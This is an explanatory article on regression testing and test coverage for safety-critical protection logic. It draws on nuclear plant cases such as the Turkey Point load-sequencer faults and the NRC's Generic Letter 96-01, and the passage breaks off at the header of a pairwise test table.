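# Regression testing after changes to safety-critical control logic

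## Protection logic, modifications and what a regression test is

Regression testing means repeating tests after a change to a system to check that the change has not affected anything it should not have. Engineers do it for all kinds of software and circuitry. It matters most in safety-critical control logic, which determines when a reactor shuts down, a railway signal clears or a flight surface moves, because a fault there can go unnoticed for years and appear only in an emergency. Developers of AI models have a similar job whenever they update a safety filter, which is a classifier or rule set that passes or blocks a model's inputs or outputs.

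Protection logic means the relays, circuits or software that turn sensor signals into a safety action, such as a reactor trip (an automatic shutdown) or the start of a pump. A demand is a real situation that requires this action. Nuclear plants provide useful examples because the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes a great deal about how their protection logic operates and how it has gone wrong. Under the 1971 standard quoted in NRC (1999), a nuclear protection system runs from the sensors to the input terminals of the device that carries out the action. It therefore includes the wiring to a pump's starter but not the pump itself.

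### A pump and three sensors

In many reactors, steam generators carry heat away from the core, and they must not run dry. If the ordinary water supply fails, a backup pump has to start without waiting for an operator. Suppose that three sensors measure the water level in one steam generator. Behind each sensor, an electronic switch compares the reading with a fixed value, the setpoint, and turns it into a two-valued signal: low or not low. Call the signals A, B and C. The pump starts when at least two of them are low:

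start = (A and B) or (A and C) or (B and C)

Engineers call this two-out-of-three voting. A single stuck sensor cannot keep the pump from starting by reading "not low", or start it needlessly by reading "low". An NRC table for one plant shows this arrangement for backup feedwater pumps. Each electrical bus has three channels for starting the pumps in a station blackout, and two must trip.

The circuit usually contains more than the vote. NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*, a training text, puts a relay-built protection system for a plant with four coolant loops at about 750 relays and 4,000 contacts. Some of that hardware forms interlocks, which allow an action only while some other condition holds. For example, an interlock might let the pump run only while its suction valve is open, because running without water would wreck the pump.

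A bypass deliberately takes a channel or a whole function out of service, usually for maintenance or during start-up. Bypassing one channel changes the vote. If sensor A is bypassed, the circuit always reads it as "not low", so B and C must both be low before the pump starts. If technicians put A in the tripped state instead, either remaining sensor can start the pump alone. In the Westinghouse design, a bypass comes off automatically once the plant leaves the conditions that permit it.

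An inhibit blocks the output while the rest of the logic keeps working. Technicians use one during tests so that the pump does not run, and they have to remember to remove it. The NRC manual describes a check for this, in which technicians trip one signal in each channel after testing the logic to confirm the position of the inhibit switch.

Latches and timers make the output depend on past signals as well as current ones. A latch keeps an action going after the signal that started it is gone. Without one, the pump would stop as soon as the water rose back above the setpoint. Reviewers who follow NRC's *Appendix 7.1-C Guidance for Evaluation of Conformance to IEEE Std. 603* (2007) look for such "seal-in" features, so that a protective action runs to completion. A timer makes the output depend on how long a signal has lasted. At some of the plants in Idaho National Laboratory's *Auxiliary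 Feedwater Reliability Study*, a 2003 survey of these backup pumps, the pumps start but no water flows until the level drops to a second setpoint or a time-delay relay times out.

NEI, the US nuclear industry's trade association, analyzed a hypothetical plant that replaces its solid-state trip logic with a digital platform. The new logic might trip the reactor for no reason, fail to trip it when it should, trip it too late, or withdraw the signal before the breakers have had time to respond. In that analysis, a needless trip costs money and damages reputation, while the other three failures can lead to core damage. Protection systems rarely fail, but by the NRC manual's figures, core damage would be 1,300 times as frequent at the Surry plant and 450 times as frequent at Sequoyah if the protection system were certain to fail.

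### What counts as a modification

A modification is any change to a system's logic, settings, wiring, software or surroundings after the system has been accepted. This includes new code, but also smaller changes such as moving a pump's level setpoint by two per cent, moving one wire to a different terminal, or replacing an old relay with a new model that switches faster.

A part may need retesting even if nobody has changed it. NASA's *Software Regression Testing*, a page of the agency's engineering handbook, lists integration with other systems among the changes that call for retesting, alongside enhancements, bug fixes and configuration changes. It adds that even a small change can affect performance when a system is close to its capacity. *ISTQB Foundation Level*, in which magdalenaolak reproduces syllabus text from a certification body for software testers, also includes a new version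 of the operating system. A circuit that engineers copy from one plant to another needs retesting too. Idaho National Laboratory cautions that two backup feedwater systems with identical configurations may start on different signals and respond differently to a falling water level.

NEI's hypothetical plant shows why the definition should include the surroundings. The plant keeps its sensors and breakers and replaces only the logic between them. A trip signal that ends too soon is a fault only because the old breakers need a certain time to respond. Someone who tested the new logic alone, without considering that response time, could judge the signal correct and miss the problem.

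### Four kinds of test

Suppose that, some years after the pump went into service, engineers add a timer so that the pump ignores dips in water level shorter than five seconds. Four different tests help show whether the pump can still be trusted, and people easily mistake a pass in one for a pass in another.

Engineers ran the acceptance test before the pump entered service to find out whether the finished system met its requirements. The test results are the baseline for later comparison, and they apply to the circuit without the timer.

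Periodic in-service tests, or surveillance tests, check whether equipment that once worked still works. They are meant to detect drifting sensors, worn relays and broken contacts. The NRC's standard technical specifications for Westinghouse plants define several. In a channel check, operators compare the readings of redundant instruments. In a channel operational test, technicians inject a signal as near the sensor as they can. In an actuation logic test, they apply "various" input combinations together with each interlock state that the circuit needs. Plants do most of this testing in overlapping parts, because a full run with real pumps and valves has to wait for a shutdown.

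Overlapping tests can still leave parts of a circuit untested. The NRC's *Testing of Safety-Related Logic Circuits* (1996), a letter to every US reactor licensee, describes what Detroit Edison found at its Fermi 2 plant in 1994. One procedure tested the electrical side of a pump's start logic and another tested the instrument side, but neither tested the conductors that joined the two. The procedures also did not check that the pump's breaker would stay open while its supply voltage was too low. The NRC thought that such omissions usually involved very small portions of a circuit, and it knew of no event in which one had left a safety system unavailable when needed.

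A test of the modification itself checks whether the change does what its designers intended. For the timer, a four-second dip should not start the pump, but a six-second dip should. If the change is a repair, testers call this a confirmation test, and it at least repeats the steps that used to produce the failure. In the 1996 letter, the NRC told licensees to carry out full functional testing of any modification to safety-related logic and not to rely on routine surveillance for this. For example, the pump's monthly procedure dates from before the timer, so a technician who holds the low-level signal for a minute will see the pump start whether the delay is five seconds or fifty.

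The regression test checks whether anything else has changed. It checks whether every pair of sensors still starts the pump, whether the latch still holds, and whether the open-valve interlock still blocks a start when the valve is shut. ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-1, as given in imbus' glossary page *regression testing*, applies the term to testing after modifications to an item "or to its operational environment". Squoring's *Regression Testing* includes a definition from ISO/IEC 90003 that begins "selective retesting". The retesting is selective mostly because of cost. NASA accepts that retesting all of a complex system can be prohibitively expensive, but for safety-critical code it wants every safety test repeated even after a minor change.

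### Verification, validation and the oracle

Verification means checking that a system matches its specification, and validation means checking that it does what the plant needs. NRC guidance describes both, though it doesn't use that pair of terms. Reviewers confirm that the requirements in the design basis are adequate and verify that the system meets them.

The timer could pass verification but fail validation. The specification gives five seconds and the engineers measure five seconds, so verification succeeds. But if a burst feedwater pipe left only three seconds to start the pump, the pump would start too late, and no comparison with the specification would reveal the problem. Regression tests are mostly verification, so they usually won't detect a requirement that was wrong from the start.

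Any test also needs an oracle, a source for the correct result against which the actual one is compared. For the pump's vote, the formula can serve as the oracle. After a modification, the most convenient oracle is often the old version. Testers give both versions the same inputs and look for differences. This works only for behaviour that should stay the same, and any mistake already in the old version counts as correct. An oracle can also be too lenient. The deficiencies at Fermi 2 included acceptance criteria that permitted performance outside the plant's own technical limits, so a technician could run the right test, observe a wrong result and record a pass.

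### Why almost every test set is a sample

The pump circuit has five two-valued inputs: three level signals, the valve interlock and the test inhibit. *n* such inputs have 2ⁿ combinations, so the circuit has 32. The pump should start in only four of them (at least two low signals, valve open, inhibit off). Adding a bypass switch for each sensor and a reset button for the latch raises the number of combinations to 512.

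Small blocks of logic are easy to test exhaustively. A two-out-of-four vote has only 16 input combinations, and the semi-automatic tester in the NRC manual steps through every trip and non-trip combination of a chosen function, then lights a green or red lamp to show the result. The tester does not cover the input relays and their contacts, which technicians test separately.

Larger blocks soon become impractical to test exhaustively. In *Development of Software Test-based Reliability Assessment Method*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) tested the low coolant pressure trip, one of 19 trip functions in a Korean digital protection system. They emulated the processor in software and ran 705,892,684 test cases in 76 hours on sixteen processors, or about 2,580 a second. The table compares that rate with a more typical rate of one test per second.

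| Two-valued inputs | Combinations | At 1 test per second | At 2,580 tests per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 32 seconds | about 0.01 seconds |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 12 days | about 7 minutes |
| 40 | 1,099,511,627,776 | about 34,800 years | about 13.5 years |

Even the 706 million cases were a chosen subset. Lee and colleagues kept only the situations in which the reactor should trip, and excluded those in which an operator's bypass should block the trip. They limited pressures below the setpoint to those the fastest pipe break could produce between two readings, a range of 51 steps on the digital scale. Because the correct output was "trip" in every case, the oracle was trivial, and the program produced a trip signal every time. This is strong evidence against missed trips in this program, but the tests did not check for needless trips. The researchers also point out that the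 program would produce no signal if the operating system failed to call it.

Memory and timing add far more cases to test than the table suggests. When all three level signals are at "not low", the latch should keep the pump running if it started a minute ago; otherwise the pump should stay off. The correct output depends on earlier inputs, so a tester has to test sequences of inputs. With *n* inputs and *k* steps there are 2ⁿᵏ sequences, so ten steps of the five-input pump give 2⁵⁰, about a thousand times the table's figure for forty inputs. If the logic includes a timer, the tester also has to consider how long each input lasts. A four-second dip and a six-second dip go through the same combinations in the same order, but only the longer one should start the pump. The Korean trip function also depends on timing. Its operators may lower the setpoint during a shutdown, but not twice within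 a set delay, so the correct response to a given pressure depends on when they last pressed the button to lower it.

Almost every test set for real protection logic is therefore a sample, and whether the sample is enough depends on what people want to conclude from it. Test adequacy means that a set of tests meets a stated criterion. If the criterion is to check that each pair of sensors starts the pump, three tests are adequate. If it is to try every combination of the five inputs, 32 tests are needed, and they may still leave the latch untested. Engineers often state the criterion as coverage, the share of a list of elements that the tests exercise. However, a test can exercise a faulty part and still pass if another part hides the effect, which is called masking.

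According to a note to the definition on the imbus page, whether a regression set is sufficient depends on the item and on the modification. An adequate set can therefore become inadequate even if its tests stay the same. Suppose the engineers give the pump a sixth input, an interlock that blocks a start when the supply voltage is low, which raises the number of input combinations to 64. They rerun the 32 old tests at normal voltage and all of them pass, but none checks whether the interlock blocks a start at low voltage.

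## How a fault stays hidden when tests exercise only part of the logic

Protection logic can contain a fault and still pass a test, because a test reveals a fault only if four things happen. First, the test has to run the faulty instruction or send a signal to the faulty contact. Second, the fault has to produce an internal value that correct logic would not have produced. Third, the effect of that wrong value has to reach an output. Fourth, a person or instrument has to compare that output with a sound oracle and notice the difference.

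In the early 1990s the computer scientist Jeffrey Voas used the terms execution for reaching the fault, infection for disturbing the state, and propagation for carrying the disturbance to an output. Masking is a failure of propagation. Later textbooks added revealability, the requirement that the test check the output that went wrong.

### A missing wire

Suppose a technician replaces a relay in the backup pump's start circuit and leaves one wire off, so that sensors B and C can no longer start the pump without A. A can still start it with either B or C. Whether a test reveals the missing wire depends on which sensors the tester sets to "low" and on what the pump was doing beforehand.

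| Test | Path through B and C | Pump | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B low | Open, as it should be | Starts | Pass, because the fault changed nothing |
| A, B and C low | Open, but should conduct | Starts through A and B | Pass, because a parallel path masks the fault |
| B and C low, pump still running from an earlier test | Open, but should conduct | Keeps running | Pass, because the latch masks the fault |
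| B and C low, pump stopped | Open, but should conduct | Stays off | Fail |

Even the last test reveals the fault only if the technician checks the pump. If the procedure requires only that the low-level lamps light, the technician will record a pass when they do, whether or not the pump responds correctly.

The chance that a randomly chosen test reveals a fault is a product of four probabilities:

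P(reveal) = P(execution) × P(infection, given execution) × P(propagation, given infection) × P(oracle notices, given propagation)

If a tester picks one of the pump circuit's 32 input combinations at random, with the pump stopped and a reliable oracle, the probability of execution is 1 because every combination reaches the faulty path. B and C are both low in 8 of the 32, so the probability of infection is 1/4. Only one of those 8 also has A not low, the valve open and the test inhibit off, so the probability of propagation is 1/8. The product, 1/32, is the probability that a single test reveals the fault. The chance that the fault has gone unnoticed is still 36% after 32 tests picked this way, and 4% after 100.

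Voas's method estimates, for each place in a program, the probability that testing would reveal a fault there. The analyst runs the program on many inputs and alters its instructions and data to see how often the changes affect the output. Where the estimate is low, a fault could remain hidden through many tests. Someone who knows the circuit can do much better than chance, since testing each pair of sensors alone finds the missing wire every time. The coverage criterion MC/DC builds on the same idea by requiring tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself.

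### Where protection logic hides faults

At Fermi 2, the Detroit Edison plant whose testing gaps led to the NRC's 1996 letter, the emergency cooling logic could start a diesel generator through several parallel paths. In September 1994 the utility realized that its procedures did not test these paths separately. When a cooling-water system started during a test, the procedures also did not distinguish a start commanded by one part of the logic from a start on low pressure in another system. The NRC first wrote in *Proposed Generic Communication Testing of Safety-Related Logic Circuits* (1995) that the diesel paths "were not being tested", then added "separately" in the final letter. The added word matters because a technician who energizes two paths together and sees the diesel start has tested the logic but has not shown that both paths work.

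Latches and inhibits hide faults because their effect depends on what happened earlier. At Turkey Point, a nuclear plant in Florida, operators can block an emergency signal by pressing a button, and a relay contact should maintain the block after they release it. In May 1994 that contact had corroded. Knorr and Plunkett (1994) reported in *Inadvertent Engineered Safety Feature Actuation* that the block failed once the button was released, and a false signal started emergency equipment. Checking the block with the button still pressed would not have tested the contact. Small electric arcs normally clean such contacts as they open and close, but the plant used this one only during cooldowns and refuelling tests.

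Some logic behaves differently during start-up, maintenance or testing, or when operators control the plant from a backup panel. A test in one mode therefore gives little evidence about behavior in another. Even tests of every mode can miss a fault that appears only when the system switches between modes, and *m* modes allow up to *m*(*m* − 1) such transitions. The testing gaps at Fermi 2 included the remote shutdown panel and the switches that transfer control to an alternate panel, which operators seldom need.

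A fault can also appear only within a narrow time window. The pump's five-second timer might pass tests at four and six seconds. But if the water level recovered a few hundredths of a second after the timer ran out, the start signal might be too short for the latch to catch. Ordinary tests would almost never use that timing.

Plants also leave gaps when they test a long circuit in pieces. In overlap testing, each partial test starts before the point where the previous one stopped, so that together they cover every component. NRC's *Inadequate Testing of Relay Contacts in Safety-Related Logic Systems* (1988) describes tests that failed to overlap at the Duane Arnold plant, in two systems that supply water to the reactor. In the first half of the test, technicians isolated or blocked certain relay contacts while testing the relay that operated the equipment. In the second half, they bypassed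 the same contacts or connected a wire around them, so both halves could pass with the contacts broken. The plant's rules defined the test as covering "all relays and contacts", but the utility had apparently read this as leaving out relay contacts.

### The load sequencers at Turkey Point

The Turkey Point reactors also had a more serious fault, which involved a latch, an untested mode and a routine test that could not reveal it. *Design Defect in Safeguards Bus Sequencer Test Logic Places Both Units Outside* (1995), the utility Florida Power & Light's final report to the NRC, describes this fault and two others in the same equipment.

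A load sequencer controls the order in which emergency equipment draws power. If a plant loses its outside electricity supply, diesel generators take over, and starting every large pump at once could overload them. At Turkey Point, the sequencer disconnects the equipment within about a second. The diesel generator connects within 15 seconds, and the sequencer reconnects the equipment in blocks, starting at 16.5 seconds. If the reactor leaks coolant while the outside supply is still working, the sequencer receives a safety-injection signal, which calls for pumps to force borated water into the reactor. It then starts the emergency equipment in order without disconnecting it first.

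Florida Power & Light installed four sequencers while both reactors were shut down in 1990 and 1991, as part of an upgrade that also added two diesel generators. Each sequencer is a programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer. The reactors, Units 3 and 4, each have two redundant sets of safety equipment, A and B, so the sequencers are called 3A, 3B, 4A and 4B. The units share four high-pressure injection pumps, any two of which are enough for the accidents in the plant's safety analysis. A safety-injection signal on one unit therefore also goes to the other unit's sequencers, so that they start their pumps too.

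Each sequencer could test itself by simulating emergencies without starting any real equipment. There were sixteen steps, five for disconnecting equipment and eleven for starting it. The automatic test ran fifteen of them, about an hour apart, and left one hour idle, so a full cycle took around sixteen hours. Technicians also ran all sixteen by hand every month. The designers had considered that an accident might happen during a test, so the specification required the sequencer to stop testing and respond if it received a real signal.

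### How a real signal held the inhibit in place

The fault came from a feature that the plant needed. After a coolant leak combined with a loss of outside power, operators eventually reset the safety-injection signal. With only the loss-of-power signal left, the sequencer would then disconnect the emergency equipment and reconnect only what a loss of power requires. To prevent this, the designer added an inhibit with a latch to hold it on. According to the inspectors (NRC, 1994), only the loss-of-power part of the logic needed the inhibit, but the designer mistakenly included it in the part for a coolant leak alone.

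During some self-tests, this happened:

1. The sequencer began a step that simulated a loss of power together with a coolant leak, and the simulated signals set the inhibit.
2. At least 15 seconds into the step, a real safety-injection signal arrived while the outside power supply was working.
3. The test signal cleared, as the designers intended.
4. The real signal had arrived before the test signal cleared, so it kept the latch closed. The inhibit stayed on and blocked the start signals.

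The signal that should have started the pumps therefore kept them off.

Only five of the sixteen steps simulated a loss of power and a coolant leak together, so only those five set the inhibit. Four of them blocked a safety-injection signal from the sequencer's own unit, and the other blocked a signal from the neighbouring unit. On automatic test, a sequencer would fail to respond to its own unit's signal for about four hours in every sixteen, a probability of 25%, compared with 6.25% for the neighbouring unit's signal. A missed signal from the neighbouring unit affected one injection pump. A missed signal from the sequencer's own unit also stopped the automatic start of cooling-water pumps, fans and a pump that removes heat after shutdown. The fault had no effect in emergencies where the outside power really failed.

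Having four sequencers gave little protection. Redundancy helps when a part breaks in one cabinet and the others keep working, but this fault was in the logic design, so all four cabinets had it. If their test cycles ran in step, all four could be disabled at the same time for five hours in every sixteen.

Technicians had already modified the self-test once. It originally moved to a new step every three minutes, which wore out relays, so the utility switched it off in December 1991. In late 1992 and early 1993, the utility lengthened the steps to an hour and switched the test back on. The modification did not cause the fault, and it raised the vulnerable share of the cycle only from about 29% to 31%, because the first 15 seconds of each step were safe. The people who tested and approved the change did not find the fault either.

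### Why verification missed it

The self-test set the inhibit several times a day, so that part of the logic ran often. The inhibit caused harm only if a real signal arrived during a particular step, and the verification tests had not tried real signals during every step. The designer and an independent verifier had both overlooked how the test logic and the emergency logic interacted.

Fairly few tests were missing. In December 1994 the utility showed the regulator slides with a matrix of twelve kinds of real emergency against the sixteen test steps, making 192 combinations. *Meeting Summary* (Herschoff, 1994) includes the matrix. Going by the failures listed in the final report, the fault affected 13 of these combinations. Trying all 192 on a spare sequencer would have been tedious but possible, provided that the real signal arrived at least 15 seconds into each step. According to the utility's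 slides, the root cause was that reviewers had verified the logic in two states, testing and responding to an emergency, but had not reviewed the transition between them.

Verification had included some real signals during some test modes, which may have made matters worse. In *Reply to Notice of Violation*, Goldberg (1995) told the regulator on the utility's behalf that this testing, and the size of the whole verification program, had given "false confidence" in the design review. The independent consultants the utility hired after the failure similarly criticized the verification plan because "it relied almost completely on testing". They thought more analysis of the requirements and design would probably have found the flaw. The case supports them, since engineers found the cause within hours once they read the logic diagrams with a particular failure in mind.

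Another plant had already found a weakness in its sequencer's automatic test in July 1992, and the NRC asked other plants in *Single Failure Vulnerability of Engineered Safety Features Actuation Systems* (1993) to consider whether they had similar problems. The NRC inspectors concluded that Turkey Point's response had not addressed the automatic test. In the slides that Herschoff enclosed, the utility explained that it had considered the earlier case different partly because Turkey Point's sequencers were designed to leave test mode on a real signal, but this was the function that had failed.

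### A failure that nobody could repeat

The fault had already kept a pump from starting in May 1994, six months before anyone understood it. A corroded contact let through a false safety-injection signal, which should have started three injection pumps, but pump 4A did not start. Operators followed their procedure and reset the signal and the sequencer before anyone examined the sequencer's status, which removed the best evidence. Technicians could not reproduce the failure. They replaced two suspect relays, and the pump started repeatedly in later tests. Knorr and Plunkett concluded that the failure was intermittent.

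Those later starts seemed to confirm the repair, even though the technicians had never recreated the original failure. The failure depended on which step the self-test had reached, and nobody knew that at the time. The new relays had probably made no difference. After November 1994 the utility could reproduce the pump failure at will on a training sequencer, and it came to believe that the same logic fault had caused the original failure.

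The fault appeared again on November 3, 1994, when Unit 3 was at full power and Unit 4 was shut down for refuelling. Technicians simulated an emergency on Unit 4, and the signal reached sequencer 3A, which should have started its injection pump after three seconds but did not. About an hour later, technicians ran the sequencer's manual test, and it passed. The manual test simulates each emergency in turn but sends no real signal during any of them, so it could not have revealed the fault. Troubleshooting at the cabinet also found nothing obvious. Engineers then studied the logic diagrams and reproduced the failure on the training sequencer. By 3:45 that afternoon, the utility had turned off the self-test on all four sequencers.

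Full-scale safeguards tests had passed in November 1992 and May 1993 with the automatic self-test on. Whether a test passed depended partly on the hour it was run; the response to a safety-injection signal from the same unit would have been correct during twelve of the sixteen hours in a cycle.

### Two faults that depended on timing

The utility repeated its functional tests on the training sequencer with the self-test off and got acceptable results. It concluded that the original verification was adequate for this mode. But the software contained two more faults, both unrelated to the self-test.

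The consultants' detailed software review led to the discovery of one of them in January 1995. It affected the pumps that spray water inside the containment building to reduce the pressure after an accident. The sequencer starts these pumps 11 to 13 seconds after a safety-injection signal if it is also receiving a signal for very high containment pressure. If the pressure signal comes after 13 seconds, the pumps start at 44 seconds or later. Most equipment receives a start pulse that lasts a fixed two or five seconds. The spray pumps' pulse became shorter the closer the pressure signal came to the 13-second limit, and if the signal arrived within a window of about 60 milliseconds, the pulse could be too short to close the pump's breaker.

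The sequencer's tests included a pressure signal before 13 seconds and another after 13 seconds. These were sensible choices, but neither fell in the window. In its final report to the NRC, the utility estimated that a pressure signal that could arrive at any time in a two-minute period would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of landing in the window. At those odds, a tester choosing times at random would need nearly 1,400 attempts for an even chance of hitting it once. The utility doubted that even sophisticated timing equipment could produce the failure repeatedly, because relay timing varies by about the width of the window.

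Engineers found the other timing fault in June 1995 while verifying and validating the software changes meant to repair the first two. It occurred when a safety-injection signal came 15.5 to 16 seconds after a loss of outside power. The sequencer then sent an unnecessary one-second signal to open the breakers that supply the plant's 480-volt safety equipment, and it sent the signal to close them before the open signal had ended.

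Each breaker contains an anti-pumping circuit, which blocks a close signal that arrives together with an open signal. The breaker then closes only if both signals disappear and the close signal is sent again, but the sequencer did not repeat it. The 480-volt equipment would have stayed without power. This equipment included cooling fans for Unit 4's diesel generators and valves that must open for water to reach the reactor. None of the sixteen self-test steps simulated a coolant leak that began some seconds after the power failed. To confirm the fault, engineers had to modify the training sequencer's software so that the second signal arrived at the right moment.

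The earlier version of the utility's report, which the NRC received in February 1995, described the 60-millisecond fault but not the half-second one. By then the utility had repeated its functional tests and the consultants had assessed the software. The half-second fault had been there since 1991, but it was found only when a modification prompted another close look at the same logic.

### How much the faults mattered

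The utility estimated how much each fault added to the plant's core damage frequency, the expected number of core-damaging accidents per year.

| Fault | When it acts | What may fail to happen | Estimated addition per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latched inhibit | 5 hours of each 16-hour self-test cycle | Automatic start of emergency equipment | 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Short start pulse | A window of about 60 milliseconds | Automatic start of a containment spray pump | 3.6 × 10⁻⁹ |
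| Overlapping open and close signals | A window of half a second | Automatic reconnection of 480-volt equipment | At most 1.05 × 10⁻⁸ |

The utility estimated that the latched inhibit raised the starting figure of 6.63 × 10⁻⁵ per year by about 3.2%. It first assumed that all four sequencers were permanently disabled, which would add 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ per year. It then took a third of that, because even sequencers running in step would be disabled only about a third of the time. The utility called the result conservative and not significant for safety.

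In certain kinds of accident, one of the sequencers had a 25% chance of not responding. The estimated increase was still small because such accidents are rare and operators would probably notice and start the pumps themselves. According to the NRC inspectors, the calculation assumed that operators would fail to do so in 6% of large coolant leaks and 0.4% of small ones.

The utility calculated that, in a large leak, the fuel would stay within its temperature limit if injection began within four minutes. Six crews of operators practised on a simulator, and in the exercises without a loss of power the slowest took 3 minutes 15 seconds to get all the available equipment running. That supports the utility's conclusion, but the margin was 45 seconds, and these were short drills held soon after the fault had become known. In an earlier evaluation, in November 1994, however, the utility found a potential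 for core damage even with operator action if all four sequencers failed during a large leak. It reported the fault as one that could have created a substantial safety hazard.

### Generic Letter 96-01

Turkey Point's problem was new software, but US plants had been finding gaps in their tests of older relay circuits for years. Between 1988 and 1995 the NRC sent six information notices about such gaps, starting with the one about Duane Arnold. Information notices describe a problem and require no reply. The agency decided the notices had not worked, and in January 1996 it issued Generic Letter 96-01, *Testing of Safety-Related Logic Circuits*, which every operating plant had to answer.

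In its letter, the NRC used Fermi 2 as its detailed example. The first discoveries there, including the untested conductors between two halves of a pump's start circuit, came from a routine review of procedures in July 1994 rather than from an equipment failure. The utility kept looking for about four months and found more problems. It had not fully tested the logic that disconnects 480-volt equipment when power is short. Its partial tests did not overlap enough to cover an alternative circuit for closing the diesel generators' breakers, or several inputs for low voltage. Its tests of the reactor protection system, the core spray system and the safety relief valves were also deficient. The utility responded partly by making overlap drawings of its electrical circuits and training the people who write and review test procedures.

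The agency asked every plant to do a similar comparison, checking its test procedures against the electrical schematics and logic diagrams to make sure the tests covered every portion of the circuits, including parallel logic, interlocks, bypasses and inhibits. The request applied to the reactor protection system, the logic that starts emergency equipment, and the sequencing of loads on diesel generators. If a procedure left something out, the plant had to correct the procedure or request an exemption from the testing requirement.

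The NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety agreed that the problem needed a comprehensive response, but it preferred using existing inspection programs to issuing the letter. *Proposed Final Generic Letter, "Testing of Safety-Related Logic Circuits"* (Seale, 1995) records that the industry body NEI had also offered to help develop a more effective approach. Two committee members, Thomas Kress and William Shack, disagreed and supported the letter.

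The draft of May 1995 and the final letter both exempted plants that had already completed such a review, unless they had since modified the circuits. Only the final letter called for full functional testing after a modification and warned against relying on routine surveillance. At Turkey Point, for example, the monthly test on the new sequencers could pass indefinitely without revealing the fault because it never sent a real signal during a simulated one.

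Comparing drawings with procedures is a good way to find a contact or wire that no test touches, but it is less suited to a fault like the latched inhibit. A reviewer at Turkey Point could have marked the inhibit as tested, because the self-test set it every day, and the safety-injection input as well. No test covered the two together in a particular order, and a list of components does not show such combinations. The letter also did not define "full functional testing", so a plant could run many tests after a modification, as Turkey Point did, and still omit the combination that mattered.

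In most of the cases the NRC had collected, however, the circuits worked once they were properly tested. NRC's *Inadequate Testing of Emergency Bus Undervoltage Logic Circuitry* (1992) gives the example of the LaSalle plant, where staff simulated a loss of outside power and every affected circuit passed. The Byron and Braidwood plants changed their test methods and got the same result. This fits the agency's view that the gaps in testing were usually small and had not disabled a safety system in a real event.

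That record is reassuring about most individual gaps, but real events are too rare to test many of them. Between March 1992 and May 1994, four unplanned events at Turkey Point called on the sequencers. Two involved a loss of power, which the latched inhibit did not affect, and one was a false safety-injection signal that came while the automatic self-test was off. Only the remaining event, a false signal in May 1994, could have exposed the fault, and pump 4A failed to start. The other two pumps started, as many as the plant's safety analysis assumed.

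## Measuring how much of the logic the tests exercise

The NRC was asking plants to measure coverage when it had them compare their test procedures with their circuit drawings. Software engineers measure coverage by checking which of a program's statements and conditions the tests exercise. The result depends heavily on which elements they count, so a set of tests can reach 100% coverage by one measure and still miss a fault that tests designed to satisfy another measure would have exposed.

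### A change that the old tests do not reach

Take a simpler version of the backup pump, without the latch, the timer or the valve interlock. The pump must start when at least two of its three sensors read "low" and a maintenance switch is off. If V stands for the result of the vote and M for the switch, the program is:

start = V and not M

Three sensors and one switch have 16 combinations, and the engineers test them all. Later they add a test mode, T, so that technicians can feed simulated signals into the logic without starting the pump. The requirement is that test mode must give way to a real demand. If two real sensors read "low" and M is off, the pump must start whether T is on or off. But the programmer writes:

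start = V and not M and not T

The pump now fails to respond to real demands whenever it is in test mode, much as the Turkey Point sequencers did during some self-tests. The program gives the wrong output for four of the 32 combinations of its five inputs, those in which M is off, T is on, and two or three sensors read "low".

The engineers rerun their 16 old tests with T off, and every one passes. Repeating these tests would never reveal the fault. Ten combinations drawn at random from the 32, with repeats allowed, would be more likely to find it. Each has a 7/8 chance of missing the fault, so all ten miss it with probability (7/8)¹⁰, or about 26%.

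### Structural coverage

Structural coverage measures how much of a program's own parts the tests exercise. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) defines the usual criteria for people who write or approve aircraft software. A condition is a single true-or-false item, such as T, and a decision is the whole expression that combines the conditions. The table applies these definitions to the faulty pump program and counts V as one condition, assuming that an earlier part of the program calculates it.

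| Criterion | What the tests must do | Fewest tests for the pump | Certain to exercise the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | Run every statement | 1 | No |
| Decision coverage | Produce both outcomes of every decision | 2 | No |
| Condition coverage | Give every condition both of its values | 2 | No |
| Condition/decision coverage | Meet both of the previous criteria | 2 | No |
| MC/DC | Also show that each condition changes the outcome by itself | 4 | Yes |
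| Multiple condition coverage | Try every combination of conditions | 8 | Yes |

The 16 old tests achieve full statement and decision coverage, because they run the start instruction and make the decision both true and false. They fall short on condition coverage because T is never on. But turning T on is not enough. A tester could achieve full condition coverage with one test that has V, M and T all on and another that has all three off, and the pump correctly stays off in both. Condition/decision coverage also requires a test in which the pump starts, but a tester can meet it with one test that has only V on and another that has only M and T on. The pump behaves correctly in both of these tests too.

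Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires the tester to vary each condition while the others have values that let it affect the decision's outcome. For the pump program, only one set of four tests meets this requirement.

| Test | V | M | T | What the program does | What the requirement calls for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On | Off | Off | Starts the pump | Start |
| 2 | Off | Off | Off | Leaves it off | No start |
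| 3 | On | On | Off | Leaves it off | No start |
| 4 | On | Off | On | Leaves it off | Start |

Comparing test 1 with each of the others shows the effect of V, M and T in turn. Test 4 exposes the fault only if the tester takes the expected result from the requirement. A tester who takes it from the code will write "no start" for test 4, observe no start, and record a pass with 100% MC/DC.

People who write tests from code naturally tend to treat the code's own output as correct. Hayhurst and colleagues quote a warning about this from the guidance to DO-178B, the document aviation developers followed at the time to get software approved. Under DO-178B, engineers therefore write tests from the requirements first and measure structural coverage afterwards. If the tests have left something out, they find out why, and any new test must also come from a requirement. For the pump, the measurement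 would show that no test had demonstrated the effect of T. An engineer would then look up what test mode is supposed to do and discover the mistake.

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is less thorough than multiple condition coverage but can need far fewer tests. For *n* independent conditions, multiple condition coverage needs 2ⁿ tests, whereas MC/DC generally needs a minimum of *n* + 1. Hayhurst and colleagues report that, of 20,256 logical expressions in the software of five aircraft units from 1995, about 81% had only one condition. The difference hardly matters for those, but two expressions had 36 or more conditions. With 36 conditions, trying every combination at 100 tests a second would take about 22 years, while MC/DC might need as few as 37 tests.

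### Testing combinations of inputs

Testers can also measure coverage without looking at the code. In combinatorial testing, they list combinations of input values. A two-way or pairwise set includes every pair of values for every two inputs, a three-way set does the same for every three inputs, and so on. Because each test contains many pairs, the sets stay small. The pump's five inputs have 40 pairs of values, and these six tests include them all:

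| Sensor A | Sensor B | Sensor C | M | T | Pump |
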